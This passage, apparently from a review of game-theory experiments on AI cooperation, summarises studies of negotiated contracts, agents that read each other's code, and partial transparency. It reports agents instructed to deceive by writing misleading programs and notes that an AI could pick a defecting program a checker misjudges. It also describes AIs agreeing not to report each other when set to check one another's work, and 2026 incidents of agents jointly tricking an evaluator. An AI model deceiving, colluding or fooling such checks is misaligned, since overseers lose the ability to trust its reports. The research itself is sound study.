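The models rarely found such agreements. On these boards, both players scored more than they could have alone in 6% of games with tile contracts in code, 9% with contracts in ordinary language, 10% with points contracts, and none without a contract. Tile contracts in code raised blue's average score by 68% but did not significantly change red's.

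This is a failure of selection, since the experimenters had already provided enforcement. Red often accepted an even exchange of squares that did not benefit it. A more capable AI in red's position would presumably refuse such a contract or demand compensation. It might then get a better deal, or the two players might fail to agree.

Points contracts let the stronger side demand more. In 39% of these agreements, only one player was due to receive any points. When red made a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it secured an average of 7.4 more points than it promised to give. Red also opened every negotiation, and in points contracts it got about 60% of the negotiated points even on boards where neither player had an advantage. This fits the argument that the first player to commit can claim a larger share, although red was only the first to speak.

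More information also favoured the stronger player. In a separate test with GPT-4.1, the researchers either showed both players each other's position, chips and best route or hid these details from both. On the unequal boards, red negotiated a net gain of 12.9 points when it could see how much blue depended on it, compared with 5.1 when it could not. Blue would have had good reason to prefer a procedure that revealed only whether the two sides had agreed.

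The researchers ran each board only once for every model except GPT-4.1. Each model played only against a copy of itself, so the experiment doesn't show whether AIs from rival developers would understand each other's proposals as well as these copies did.

### Programs written by language models

In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiments, the players wrote the conditional programs themselves, as the four premises require. The researchers first tested whether language models could predict a program's behavior. They collected 239 programs that people had written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked the models whether each would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates.

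The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time. It was still right 84% of the time when every name in the code was replaced with a meaningless string, so it wasn't just recognising names such as "tit for tat". Models had more trouble with programs that made random choices.

This accuracy would be enough for the game with the caps if errors were spread evenly between cooperators and defectors. A check that caught 88% of defectors and wrongly flagged 12% of cooperators would exceed the required detection rate of (1 + 0.12)/2 = 56%. But nobody wrote these programs to deceive the models reading them. An AI that wanted to exploit the check could try many versions of a defecting program and submit one that the model misjudged.

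In the second experiment, agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote Python programs that received the opponent's code as an input. One type of agent maximised its payoff, another did so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third was instructed to deceive when this was useful. Each pair of agents wrote new programs ten times, after seeing each other's previous programs and the results so far.

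The agents played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma and a game in which they moved around a grid collecting coins. A player gains 1 point for each coin it takes, but its opponent loses 2 points if the coin is the opponent's colour.

The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often and were the only ones that often wrote code mainly to mislead its reader. But they did not score much better than their opponents. The cooperative agents lost some points to them but defended themselves fairly well, mostly by writing programs that countered the opponent's earlier tactics.

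In a simulation of competition, code that everyone could read did not reliably lead to cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. In the coin game, agents that simply maximised their payoffs replaced both the cooperative and the deceptive agents.

These games were also repeated, unlike the one-shot dilemma. The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first of the ten encounters and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents moved towards short programs resembling tit for tat, which responds only to earlier moves. Much of the cooperation may therefore have come from repetition rather than conditional commitments.

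Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that their agents had perfect access to each other's code, which real agents may lack. They also didn't use formal proofs to check the programs. Their results suggest that language models can write and interpret conditional programs, but an AI choosing one program for a single game would need to get it right the first time.

### How much programs know about each other

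Duclaux and colleagues tested the verification premise by varying how much information programs received about their opponents. The players were eight short programs, not language models, and included DUPOC, CUPOD and a program that always defects. The researchers had already worked out how these programs behave under full transparency.

Each program received a belief about which of the eight it was facing and used the same kind of threshold rule as the adapted version of DUPOC. The researchers varied the threshold, which they call caution, and the quality of the information.

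The researchers blurred a program's identity in two ways. One made programs easy to confuse if they behaved alike against most opponents, and the other if their code had a similar structure. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removed. For example, identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes three yes-or-no answers. Information that narrows the field to two programs supplies two of those answers, so the transparency is two thirds.

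At zero transparency, mutual defection is the only equilibrium, as in the original game. At full transparency, as in the simulations described earlier, every population ended up cooperating completely. Between these extremes, more transparency increased both the highest level of cooperation that an equilibrium could sustain and the level that populations reached. This held for every level of caution tested, except in narrow ranges at low transparency.

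The result supports the idea that partial verification can be useful. However, the researchers fixed the list of eight programs in advance, so the programs could not disguise themselves to exploit the blurred information. An AI that can write a new program would look for one that defects while resembling a cooperator. If it can always find one, cooperation collapses, according to the theorem about undetectable deviations.

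Duclaux and colleagues consider greater cooperation between AIs dangerous in some settings. Developers may ask AIs to check one another's work, and the AIs could agree not to report each other. If each AI is tempted to report the others, they are in a prisoner's dilemma in which people want them to defect. Limiting what the AIs know about each other could then make collusion harder.

The researchers also point to incidents in 2026 involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which AI agents worked together to trick an evaluator and some ended their own runs to obtain information for others. This behavior looks irrational for agents that cared only about their own runs, but if they cared about a shared result, they had no dilemma to solve and needed no commitments. The payoffs that experimenters assign may therefore be a poor guide to how AIs will treat each other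 in practice.

### People who can pay for cooperation

Andreoni and Varian let people change the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma before playing it. Each player could first offer to pay the other for cooperating, and then both chose their actions. Varian had proposed this kind of mechanism in 1994. Charness, Frechette and Qin (2005) relate it to an older example from economics, in which a farmer pays a rancher to keep cattle off the farmer's land.

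Promises of this kind can sustain the swap in the game with the caps, as the discussion of promises to pay showed. The mechanism only lets players reward cooperation, so they cannot promise to return payments, as they could in the public-good example, where such promises caused trouble. But Charness and colleagues note that the mechanism works only for prisoner's dilemmas with certain payoffs.

The theory predicts that players will make suitable offers and reach the efficient outcome. Andreoni and Varian found encouraging support for this, but they also found some evidence that a taste for cooperation and equality affected how people played, so we can't attribute all of the cooperation to the payments. The language models that Tewolde and colleagues tested almost never gave cooperation or equality as a reason when they played without a mechanism, but they had been told to maximise their own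 points.
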